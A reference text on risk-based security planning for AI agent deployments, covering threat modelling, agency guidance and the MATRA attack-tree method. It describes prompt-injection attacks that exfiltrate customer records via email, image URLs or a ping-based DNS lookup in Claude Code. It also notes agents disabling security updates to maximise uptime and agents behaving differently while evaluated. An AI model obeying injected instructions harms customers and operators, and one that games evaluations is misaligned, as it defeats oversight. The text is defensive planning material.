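# Planning the security of an AI deployment by risk from the start, and when to bring in outside specialists

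## What an AI deployment exposes, and what a risk-based plan is

Security planning for an AI deployment means deciding, before an organisation starts using an AI model, which attacks and failures would hurt the organisation most, which protections to build in, and who should check the result. A deployment is the model together with the data, tools, accounts and people connected to it. Many deployments are now agents, which produce text and also take actions through tools, such as sending email or changing records. A risk-based plan puts the most effort where an attack or failure is likely or would do great harm.

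Risk-based security planning was used for computer systems in general before it was applied to AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described it in the *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002), which it later replaced with the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). The newer guide is for US federal agencies, but anyone may adopt it. In November 2023 the British and American cyber security agencies, working with more than 20 international organisations, released joint guidelines for secure AI system development; the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) was among the publishers. On 7 February 2025 France's cyber security authority, ANSSI, released *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) for the AI Action Summit in Paris, co-signed by 19 bodies from 18 other countries. Agencies added guidance on AI agents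 in 2026.

### One email, followed through the system

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) apply *MATRA*, their method for analysing threats to agents, to a deployment that makes a good running example. A solo developer runs an online booking platform and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as an assistant. The developer instructs it over Telegram. It can read and answer customers' support email through a plugin, and it looks things up in the production database by running commands on the developer's workstation.

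Suppose a customer asks whether a booking can be moved to Friday. The request crosses a trust boundary at almost every step. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust.

1. The plugin copies the email and any attachment into the model's context, the text from which the model works. Anybody who knows the support address can write into that text.
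2. The agent software puts other text around it: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the recent conversation, and notes from long-term memory. A note that the agent saved while handling a hostile email last month can come back today among the trusted material.
3. In many deployments a search component also adds passages from stored documents, such as a refund policy. Whoever can edit those documents can put words in front of the model.
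4. The assembled text goes to the model, which in this case runs on the servers of another company, Anthropic. Customer data leaves the developer's control here.
5. The model returns text, and part of that text is a command to run, in this case a database query. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model at this point as an untrusted generator of code, whose output needs checking before anything executes it.
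6. The command runs under an account. The login details sit in a file in the agent's workspace, and they open the whole production database, which the payment system and the reporting dashboard share. The database checks what the account may do. Who wrote the email plays no part.
7. The rows come back into the context, the model drafts a reply, and a messaging tool sends it. Data can leave the system here too.
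8. The logs keep a copy of whatever the operator chose to record, which may include customers' details. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want providers to treat logs as sensitive data for that sort of reason.

Van hamme and colleagues count seven assets in this small deployment, including the database, the login details and the platform's customers. Customers are included because an attacker who steers the agent can write to them in the developer's name and ask for their passwords.

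### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

A dishonest customer could attach a file to the email containing instructions that a person would not notice, for example in zero-width characters, telling the agent to fetch other customers' records and mail them out. If the model complies, the whole attack happens within a single turn, and every component has worked as designed. This is called prompt injection, where instructions hidden in what a model reads make it act for someone other than its user or operator.

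Security staff who know web applications tend to treat prompt injection as a form of SQL injection, the old attack in which text typed into a form ends up running as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers this comparison dangerous. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database as a parameter, which the database engine never interprets as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the operator's rules and a stranger's email.

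Developers do label the parts of a model's input, using tags that mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far these labels reach inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag was present. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Text written in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user input. The scores depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded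 2% of the time where this role confusion, or misidentification of a text's source, was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if role confusion helps attacks succeed.

Could better training fix this? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot do so completely. Take one internal representation and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any guesser can reach is

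$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9 the best guesser is still wrong one time in twenty. Only with no overlap at all does the error reach zero, and words like "should" and "write" enter the model as the same vector whether the operator or a stranger typed them.

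The proof is weaker than its title suggests. The overlap is clear for single words, but a model works mostly with representations that already reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for those instead of deriving it. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that defences fail often. The record of broken defences is probably better evidence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, reviews that record and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard boundary.

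The proof does not cover systems in which something outside the model controls whether an action may go ahead, which matters a good deal for planning. For example, if ordinary software limits which addresses the agent can write to, that limit holds however thoroughly an email has manipulated the model.

### Most of the system is ordinary IT

Only one of the eight steps above takes place inside the model. The others involve a mail plugin, files, a database, accounts and a network. For example, an attacker could copy the login file from the developer's workstation without using prompt injection. ANSSI says that the infrastructure under an AI system has the same vulnerabilities as any other, and that an attack on the hosting is both plausible and critical.

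The connections between model and tools are also code, often written in a hurry. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, across 11 frameworks for building such systems. Many real attacks combine the new kind of weakness with the old. One of the eleven cases in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concerns Claude Code, a programming agent. It required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for `ping`, a harmless-looking network test. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookup that `ping` performs. The attack started with prompt injection and relied on an incomplete list of commands that needed approval.

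### Risk, control, residual risk, least privilege

NIST defines risk as a measure of how much a potential event threatens someone, which typically depends on the harm the event would cause and the likelihood that it will occur. A control is any measure that lowers the harm or the likelihood. NIST's glossary defines residual risk as the portion of risk that remains after security measures are in place.

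In an invented example, a leak of the customer table has a one in ten chance of happening in a year and would cost €200,000, so the risk is €20,000 a year. Limiting the agent's email to a list of approved recipients cuts the chance to one in fifty. The residual risk is then €4,000 a year, and a named person either accepts it or refuses to launch. Real assessments seldom have figures this clean. NIST cautions that assessments are often imprecise, that they depend on the skill and subjectivity of the people doing them, and that they stay valid only for a limited time because systems and threats change.

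The event need not involve an attacker, so a plan that covers only attacks would miss some risks. In an example from Van hamme and colleagues, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid". Every booking older than 90 days disappears, including the paid ones, customers get cancellation notices, and the payment system starts attempting refunds.

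Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. It is important in AI deployments because it limits the harm whether or not the model has been fooled. David C passes on a simple version from an online discussion, in which a model processing information from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's. While the booking assistant handles a customer's email, it should be able to see only that customer's bookings. This is hard to apply because the same agent also takes orders from the developer, who needs much wider access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies this as an open research problem, because an agent's job changes with each request and so doesn't suit the fixed list of permissions that a phone app can have.

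David C says prompt injection will remain a residual risk whatever product an organisation buys. He recommends logging enough to notice failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries. He also says a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

### Three ways to plan

The simplest plan is a fixed checklist. ANSSI supplies a long one that includes multi-factor authentication for administrators and integrity checks on model files. A checklist is inexpensive, needs little expertise, and catches the routine omissions behind many break-ins. But it is the same for every organisation, so an item on least privilege won't reveal that a particular agent has write access to the table the payment system uses. Van hamme and colleagues criticise the well-known public catalogues of AI threats for the same reason: they describe classes of problem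 but not which ones matter in a given workflow.

A compliance target goes further because somebody can enforce it. US federal agencies, for instance, may not waive the mandatory standards that NIST issues. Customers and regulators like such targets because they can verify them. The weakness is that whoever wrote the standard sets the target, and a team working towards it will produce the evidence an assessor asks for. If the standard predates agents or barely covers them, the booking assistant can comply fully and still mail out the customer table.

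Ranking starts from the deployment itself. The planners list what could go wrong with its assets and tools, estimate how likely and how harmful each event is, and address the most serious risks first. Of the three methods, only this one shows where to spend time or money next, but it also depends most on judgement. Van hamme and colleagues concede that their own analysis, which uses attack trees (diagrams of an attacker's steps), is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted, and that its likelihoods come from expert opinion. Ranking can also lead planners to neglect basic measures such as backups, because few people in a workshop find them exciting.

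The usual compromise is therefore a baseline that everyone applies without argument, plus a ranking of the risks particular to the system. ANSSI's checklist combines the two by including "perform a dedicated risk analysis" as an item. The 2023 guidelines similarly combine standard security practice with an assessment of the threats to the specific system. The case for this combination rests on reasoning, not measured results. A baseline includes protections that planners might not think of themselves, and the ranking covers risks specific to the system that the baseline leaves out.

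### Kinds of outside help

An organisation can pay outside specialists, people who neither built the system nor work for its owner, to check any of this. Sellers use the names of these services loosely, so it helps to define them.

- In a design review, specialists read the plans and diagrams and look for structural mistakes, such as a support assistant that holds the master password to the database. They can do this before any code exists.
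- A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system within a fixed time. The testers would try the booking platform's servers, accounts and plugins.
- In AI red teaming the testers act as an adversary with a goal, and manipulating the model's behaviour is one of their means. They might write support emails until one of them extracts another customer's records.
- An audit compares the organisation's controls and paperwork with a written standard. Certification is the formal statement that the organisation met it.
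- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds and reports a flaw under published rules. It has no fixed team, and the organisation pays for results instead of days.

Tests of a model's dangerous abilities are a separate subject. They assess whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyber attack, and the results apply wherever the model runs. The developer of the booking platform can learn almost nothing from them about whether a stranger's email can empty the customer table, because that depends on the tools, accounts and permissions around the model. In their 2023 guidelines, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners make a related distinction. They ask providers to release a system only after security evaluation, such as benchmarking and red teaming, and leave other tests, such as those for safety or fairness, out of scope.

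## Deciding how much security work a deployment needs

A tool that tidies staff memos needs less security work than an agent that pays invoices. The amount of work depends on a few features of the deployment, such as how much data it can reach. An organisation settles most of these features early, often without realising that it is making security decisions.

### Decisions that come before the security work

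The first decision is whether the task needs AI at all. On the booking platform described earlier, a customer who wants to move a booking to Friday could use a web form. Ordinary code would check the login and show that customer's bookings, and no text from strangers would reach a model. An assistant might still be useful for complaints that fit no form, but it would need far less access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) released with five partner agencies in May 2026, recommends considering such alternatives for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes.

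Somebody then has to own the risk, with the authority to refuse the launch as well as approve it. In its 2026 guidelines, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) asks public bodies to nominate an accountable owner and to require formal approval before development starts. A supplier can't take this role. It may owe damages under the contract, but if customers' records leak, they will still blame the organisation they gave their records to.

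The next choice is what to buy and what to build. NCSC-IE wants public bodies to compare a cloud service, their own servers and openly available models on cost, control, data location, security assurance and long-term maintenance. Buying moves some work to the supplier, such as patching the software that runs the model, but decisions about access mostly stay with the buyer. On the booking platform, for example, no supplier will check the developer's own connection to the production database.

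Security terms belong in the procurement specification, the document that tells suppliers what to offer. NCSC-IE asks buyers to define them there and not after choosing a vendor. The likely reason is bargaining power, since bidders competing for a contract will accept duties that a supplier already chosen would treat as an expensive extra. NCSC-IE spreads the terms over several of its principles. Together they cover:

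- where the supplier stores data, how long it keeps prompts and outputs, and whether it may train models on them
- which company provides the underlying model, and which other firms will process the data
- encryption, a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and a deadline for telling the customer about an incident
- evidence of security, such as a list of software components, a patching record and reports by independent assessors
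- named contacts and an agreed procedure for handling an incident together
- deletion of the data when the contract ends, with written confirmation

A buyer should also ask for notice of any update that changes the model's behaviour. NCSC-IE expects organisations to retest after model updates, which a buyer can't do without knowing about them. The buyer should also ask for permission for its own testers to attack the service, since a later test may otherwise breach the supplier's terms of use.

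Small buyers of a mass-market assistant will rarely be able to negotiate any of this, but they can still check the published terms against the list. If the terms fall short, they can choose another product or keep sensitive data out of this one.

### Five features and a sorting procedure

NCSC-IE ties the level of control to four features: how much of the system the organisation built, how broad the system's access to data is, whether the public can reach it, and how consequential its outputs are. The organisation has to test and patch whatever it builds. Broad access makes a single leak more harmful, and public exposure means some users will be hostile. When outputs are consequential, an ordinary mistake can hurt someone. For example, a person wrongly told that they have no right to a benefit may never apply for it.

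If a deployment uses agents, their power to act has to be a fifth feature. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

The sorting procedure below combines all five. It is original to this reference, no agency has issued it, and nobody has tested it on a sample of real deployments. The reader answers the questions in order and stops at the first yes.

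1. Can the system make a change that would be costly or hard to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to a customer, without a person approving that particular change? If so, the outcome is **high**.
2. Could a wrong output cost somebody money, medical care or a legal right before anyone checked it? If so, the outcome is **high**.
3. Can outsiders get text to the model without a member of staff choosing to submit it, while the system also holds or can reach information that they should not see? If both are true, the outcome is **high**.
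4. Can outsiders send it text, does it search internal data by itself, can it take small reversible actions, or did the organisation build or connect any part of it? One yes is enough for a **middle** outcome.
5. If nothing above applies, the outcome is **low**.

The third question combines exposure and data because each is much less dangerous without the other. A public chatbot with access only to a library's opening hours can embarrass the library but has nothing to leak. A tool that reads job applications is riskier because every applicant writes text that the model reads, and the model may also have access to other applicants' files.

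A low-risk deployment needs the organisation's usual security baseline, a check of the supplier, rules for staff and a page of documentation. For a medium-risk deployment, the organisation should also write a threat analysis and have its own staff try to attack the system before launch. For a high-risk deployment, it should also rank all the risks, set explicit conditions for launch, release the system in stages and consider hiring outside testers.

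The assessment of the booking assistant stops at question 1, because the assistant can write to customers and run commands on the production database. Suppose instead that the developer approves every outgoing reply and that, while handling a customer's email, the assistant can see only that customer's bookings and can't change anything. The first three answers then become no and the outcome drops to middle, but the developer has to spend time reading drafts.

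These thresholds leave room for judgement. A loss that would ruin a solo developer is trivial for a ministry, so the risk owner should write down what "costly" means before answering.

### Two Irish deployments compared

NCSC-IE works through two hypothetical deployments at different points on the scale. In the first, a government department gives about 500 staff a browser-based AI assistant for drafting, ideas and analysis. The vendor runs the assistant, which works only with what users type or upload.

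In the second, a large department that answers several hundred thousand public enquiries a year builds its own chatbot. It runs an open-source model on a private cloud, partly to keep control of citizens' questions. One version answers the public and another helps caseworkers find and apply policy, but neither decides eligibility.

| | Browser assistant | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data within reach | Whatever the user submits; no mailboxes, calendars or shared files | Public version: text cleared for release. Internal version: internal guidance as well. No live case files or personal data in either |
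| Approval | The IT steering committee signs off once | A steering group under the chief information officer approves each stage |
| Design | Rules on what staff may submit, login with a second factor, review of the vendor's certificates and data terms | Separate security zones for the public side, the internal side and the core; checks on every document added |
| Threat analysis | Based on responsibilities shared with the vendor | Covers hostile users, prompt injection, leaks of internal text, overload attacks, the document pipeline and theft of the model |
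| Tests before full release | Four-week pilot | Accuracy on a fixed set of questions, attacks on the model, content-safety tests, penetration test, red teaming |
| Who tests | A small group of staff; outside assessors only through the vendor's certificates | Independent outsiders do the red teaming; NCSC-IE names no tester for the rest |
| Maintenance | Monthly review of logs and settings, yearly review of the rules, tests of significant vendor updates | Monitoring for abuse and declining quality, patching by the department, tests of new model versions, yearly penetration test |
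| Retirement | The vendor confirms that it deleted prompts and outputs | The department deletes the model, documents, prompts and logs, and verifies this |

The sorting procedure rates the assistant low and the chatbot high, because the public can write to the chatbot and it also holds internal guidance. These ratings match those in the guidelines, but this is weak evidence that the procedure works, since it draws on the same guidelines.

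A file from outside may contain hidden instructions, so NCSC-IE has the department tell staff to upload only documents they have inspected in full. This is a weak point in the plan for the assistant, because people can't reliably spot instructions written in invisible characters. The assistant's lack of access to any mailbox or shared drive protects the department better, because it limits the damage from a manipulated assistant mostly to a misleading answer and the material in that conversation.

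The vendor's certificates don't close this gap. ISO 27001, one of the certifications NCSC-IE accepts, is a standard for managing information security, and a vendor can hold it without anyone having tested whether a hostile document can steer the assistant. Relying on certificates is reasonable while the assistant has access to so little, but it wouldn't be if an update connected the assistant to staff mailboxes. The department's tests of vendor updates should catch such a change.

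Much of the extra work on the chatbot comes from building it rather than using a hosted service, where the vendor would patch the software and protect the model. Even with a hosted service, the department would still have to keep internal guidance out of the public version and test how it responds to attacks. NCSC-IE gives no costs or staff days for either deployment, so the comparison can help in judging the relative amount of work but not in setting a budget.

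### When the system can act

Neither Irish system can change anything by itself. The May 2026 guidance is about systems that can. Its six authoring agencies come from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, with two of them American. They group the risks of agents under five headings:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker steals its identity. One example is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings.
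- Design and configuration risks include checking permissions once at start-up and relying on the answer from then on.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent can invent a result and the next can accept it as true.
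- Accountability risks appear when several agents contribute to a decision, such as a payment, and nobody can work out which of them caused the error.

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an agent that manages procurement approvals and writes to vendors. For convenience, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to modify contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to act for them.

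Reviewers looking at that tool alone could easily have approved it, because the danger came from its connections to other parts of the system and grew after launch. Organisations should therefore apply the sorting procedure to the whole system, and repeat it whenever an agent gains a tool, a data source or another agent that depends on it.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this rules out much of what businesses buy agents for. An agent that handles refunds or supplier contracts saves money by working with payments and confidential records. Cybersecurity Dive's report on the guidance describes businesses rushing to adopt AI tools in their workflows. The agencies also note that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, so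 their advice is hard to reconcile with practice they know about.

They recommend a gradual rollout, in which an organisation begins with clearly defined low-risk tasks, restricts what the agent can do, and widens its access and independence in phases. The organisation uses continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to pull back. People approve high-impact actions throughout, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions count as high-impact.

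This answers part of the objection. An invoice agent could start by matching invoices to orders and drafting payments for staff to release, which already saves some labour. But the agencies set no threshold for moving to the next phase, and admit that current evaluation methods can miss critical security problems. They also warn that agents may behave differently while being evaluated.

A pilot without incidents is also weak evidence of security because attackers have little reason to target an agent that can't yet do anything valuable. The pilot can still reveal mistakes the agent makes in ordinary use. When expanding the agent's access, it is safer to grant each new permission only if the risk owner could accept the loss from its worst misuse. Some profitable uses will fail this test, and the objection still applies to them.

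### What ETSI and NIST add

Planners can take their basic requirements from an existing European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It sets out 13 principles, which contain 72 actions by NCSC-IE's count. The principles run from design to the disposal of data and models. Nine of them concern design and development, and these include assessing threats, securing the supply chain, and documenting data, models and prompts.

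For each principle, the ETSI standard indicates which parties in the supply chain are mainly responsible. A buyer can put those duties into the procurement specification and ask bidders how they meet them. Companion documents give examples of implementation and guidance on assessing whether a system conforms. The standard is a baseline and does not specify how much further a high-risk deployment should go.

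ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked directive or regulation, which suggests that the standard binds an organisation only if a contract or another rule requires it. NCSC-IE notes that a separate European standard for the EU AI Act's cyber security requirements is still in preparation.

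The American counterpart, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is only a preliminary draft. It adds AI considerations to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The profile is written for organisations that already have a security programme, so it is a poor starting point for a solo developer, but a company that already uses the framework can see where AI changes its priorities. Only one of the profile's three areas concerns securing AI systems. The others cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

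Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives one example of the advice, which is that the relevant teams should understand which business outcomes rely on AI and be able to respond when it makes errors. The firm describes the profile as voluntary for most organisations. Another legal commentary, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark for reasonable security. Although this is a forecast about a draft, the possibility gives larger companies a reason to follow the profile.

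Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later that year. In August it published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), which records requests for more specific risk-based guidance and example use cases to inform the next draft. NIST is also developing sets of controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents, which should eventually be more practical than the profile for someone planning a deployment. Searches for later versions may need the term "super intelligence", which an executive order tells federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

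## Finding and ranking the risks

Once an organisation knows how much security work its deployment needs, it has to decide which risks to tackle first. Van hamme and colleagues adapted NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment into MATRA, a method for making this decision. The planner diagrams the system, rates the harm to each asset, builds attack trees and scores them. The researchers apply the method to the booking assistant, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

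### Drawing the system and rating the harm

The planner first uses the architecture documents, source code and configuration to draw a data flow diagram. The diagram shows each program, data store and outside party, with arrows for the data that moves between them and lines for the trust boundaries. The planner then uses the diagram to list the assets, meaning whatever the organisation needs to protect. On the booking platform, these are the production database, the login details, the messaging accounts, the files in the agent's workspace, the agent's memory, the agent software and the platform's users.

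The diagram also records where each part runs. OpenClaw can run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) inside a sandbox, an isolated container that the developer can cut off from the network. The tool that sends email and Telegram messages runs outside the sandbox.

Next, the planner decides whose actions to consider, keeping only sources of harm with a believable motive and a way to reach the system. Van hamme and colleagues include three kinds of attacker: a malicious customer with low technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, and an outsider who plants instructions on web pages the agent may read. They also include accidents, which need no motive.

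For every asset, the planner then asks the people who run the business what would happen if one of these sources exposed it, altered it or made it unavailable. The answer is one of three grades:

- Low: the disruption or loss is limited and recovery is quick.
- Moderate: the loss is noticeable, and recovery takes effort and extra resources.
- High: operations suffer major disruption, or the organisation loses a lot of money or reputation. Recovery is slow or may be impossible.

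The grade can depend on the source. If an attacker obtains the login details, the impact is High, but if the same details are exposed by accident, it is Low. The planner turns the answers into scenarios, each naming an asset, a type of loss and a concrete harm. Eight of the booking platform's nine scenarios have High impact, so the ranking depends mostly on likelihood. The exception is an attacker corrupting the agent's memory.

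### Building an attack tree

An attack tree breaks one harmful outcome down into the steps an attacker must complete. The outcome goes at the top. Below it are the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve, and below each objective are the routes to it, any one of which is enough.

Suppose a malicious customer wants other customers' records. The tree, slightly shortened, looks like this:

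- Customers' records leave the production database. This requires both objectives below.
  - The attacker gets control of the agent.
    - A support email or its attachment contains hidden instructions.
  - The data gets out.
    - The agent runs a shell command that uploads the records to the attacker's server.
    - The agent emails the records to the attacker.
    - The agent's Telegram reply includes an image whose web address contains the records.
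    - The reply includes a link whose address contains the records, and somebody clicks it.

The image route is the least obvious. To display an image, an app has to request it from the server named in the image's address. If that server belongs to the attacker and the address ends in a customer's name and phone number, the request sends them to the attacker. Telegram fetches such images automatically, so the data leaks even if the developer clicks nothing.

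Public catalogues of attack techniques, such as those from OWASP and MITRE, help at this stage. The planner checks them against the diagram and keeps only the techniques that the architecture makes possible and that could lead to the outcome this tree covers. A database query heavy enough to crash the platform, for example, belongs in a separate tree for outages.

### Scoring the tree

The planner gives every route a likelihood based on two judgements. One is capability fit, which compares the attacker's capability with the skill the route requires. The fit is high if the attacker has enough skill, moderate if the attacker is one grade short, and low if the attacker is two grades short. The other judgement is residual success likelihood, the chance that the route works despite the controls already in place. If no control applies to a route, this is high. The appendix to the MATRA paper combines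 the two as follows:

| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within each objective the planner takes the highest likelihood, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. Across objectives the planner takes the lowest, because the attacker has to achieve all of them and the hardest one limits the attack. With Low counted as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, the rule is

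$$\text{risk} = \Big(\min_{\text{objectives}}\ \max_{\text{routes}}\ \text{likelihood}\Big) \times \text{impact}$$

A score of 1 means very low risk, 2 low, 3 or 4 moderate, 6 high and 9 very high.

Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of the customer leak High because disclosing personal data has regulatory consequences. They then score three set-ups:

| Set-up | Getting control of the agent | Getting the data out | Risk |
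|---|---|---|---|
| Default, no sandbox | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| The same sandbox, email only to approved recipients, links in replies cleaned | 3 | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The sandbox stops shell commands inside it from uploading the records, which lowers the likelihood of that route. But the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and can still email the records, and the Telegram app still fetches images. The highest likelihood among the routes therefore stays at 3, and so does the objective's likelihood.

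To lower the score, the developer has to close the remaining routes. A list of approved recipients stops the agent from emailing a stranger. Software that removes or rewrites suspicious web addresses in the agent's replies closes the image and link routes. The sandbox is still necessary to keep the shell route closed.

The likelihood that the attacker gets control of the agent is 3 in every row. The agent's job is to process customers' emails, so the developer can't keep them out. All of the improvement comes from limiting what a manipulated agent can do.

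In this scoring system, controls that only reduce likelihood can't bring a High-impact scenario's score below 3. To lower it further, the developer would have to reduce the harm, for instance by letting the assistant access only the bookings of the customer it is answering.

### Risks without an attacker

MATRA scores accidents in the same way. In the earlier example, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings and the agent leaves out the word "unpaid". This kind of accident does damage only if the model writes a wrong command and that command changes data. A wrong command doesn't harm the records if the database rejects it or if it only reads data.

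Capability doesn't apply to an accident, so the planner estimates directly how likely the mistake is. Van hamme and colleagues rate that likelihood Moderate. The likelihood that the command goes through is High, since the agent has unrestricted write access. The lower of the two likelihoods is 2 and the impact is 3, so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database account, the likelihood that a command changes data falls to Low, and the risk falls to 1 × 3 = 3.

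The score of 6 depends on a convention that gives a scenario the highest impact grade among its sources of harm. In the assessment, an attacker who corrupts the database causes High impact and an accident causes only Moderate, but the accident gets the attacker's grade. With its own grade, the accident would go from 4 to 2 and rank lower from the start.

The read-only account also stops the agent from cancelling any bookings, including those the developer wants cancelled. Van hamme and colleagues offer an alternative in which the database holds each change until a person confirms it. A developer who uses the agent to make changes will probably need that alternative.

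A third scenario for the same database needs different protection. A competitor hides an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The instruction makes the agent match every booking with every other, which for 10,000 bookings produces 100 million rows and can take the platform down. The default score is 9. A read-only account wouldn't help because the query only reads data, and the sandbox doesn't help because the agent needs to reach the database to do its job. Limiting how long queries can run, checking what resources each one needs before it runs, and capping connections lower the score to 3.

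### How much to trust the scores

The score of 3 for the customer leak depends on the judgement that getting the data out takes more skill than the customer has. Otherwise the capability fit would be high, and on these scales a route with high capability fit never falls below Moderate likelihood, however good the controls are. The judgement is easy to dispute, because Van hamme and colleagues also write that the attack requires no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions. If a planner took that literally and rated the required skill as Low, the likelihood after all the controls would be Moderate and the risk would be 6.

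Because the likelihoods rest on expert opinion, Van hamme and colleagues use coarse scales and record a rating for every route, so that others can find and challenge the judgement. They also suggest using results from attack tests or operational logs to improve the ratings, but haven't done so yet.

Taking only the easiest route creates a different error. Suppose three independent routes to the same objective each have a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

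$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^3 = 0.488$$

or about 49%, while the rule counts only 20%. If the routes share a weakness, so that they tend to succeed or fail together, the true figure is closer to 20%.

Across objectives, the rule can overstate the risk. If an attacker needs two independent steps that each succeed half the time, both succeed in only 25% of attempts, but taking the lower value gives 50%. Since the rule can also understate the risk within an objective, a planner can't tell from the score which error is larger.

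Van hamme and colleagues recommend looking at all the open routes as well as the easiest one. This gives a fairer view of the sandbox, which closed one of the four routes without changing the score. The tree is also worth keeping after scoring, because the score alone doesn't show how many routes remain open.

The evidence for MATRA comes from one modelled deployment with a single agent. Nobody has shown that higher MATRA scores correlate with more incidents, or that planners who use the method make better choices than those who don't.

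### The case against risk matrices

The last step of MATRA uses a risk matrix, a table that combines likelihood and impact grades into a risk level. Engineers and managers have used such tables for decades, and critics have long attacked them. In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same rating, and sometimes the smaller risk gets the higher one.

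Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox's work. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. A US military standard classes both leaks as frequent, but it rates the first as medium risk because its severity is negligible, and the second as high risk. Yet the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

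Such errors are most likely when frequent events are mild and rare events are severe, as is true of many real risks. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's proof with a two-by-two matrix in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and the line between low and high is 0.5, an event with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65. The matrix rates it medium risk because its severity is low and its frequency is high, but the product of the two is only 0.065. An event with severity and frequency both at 0.375 is rated low risk, although its product is about 0.14, more than twice as large. In a case like this, choosing at random would be better than following the matrix.

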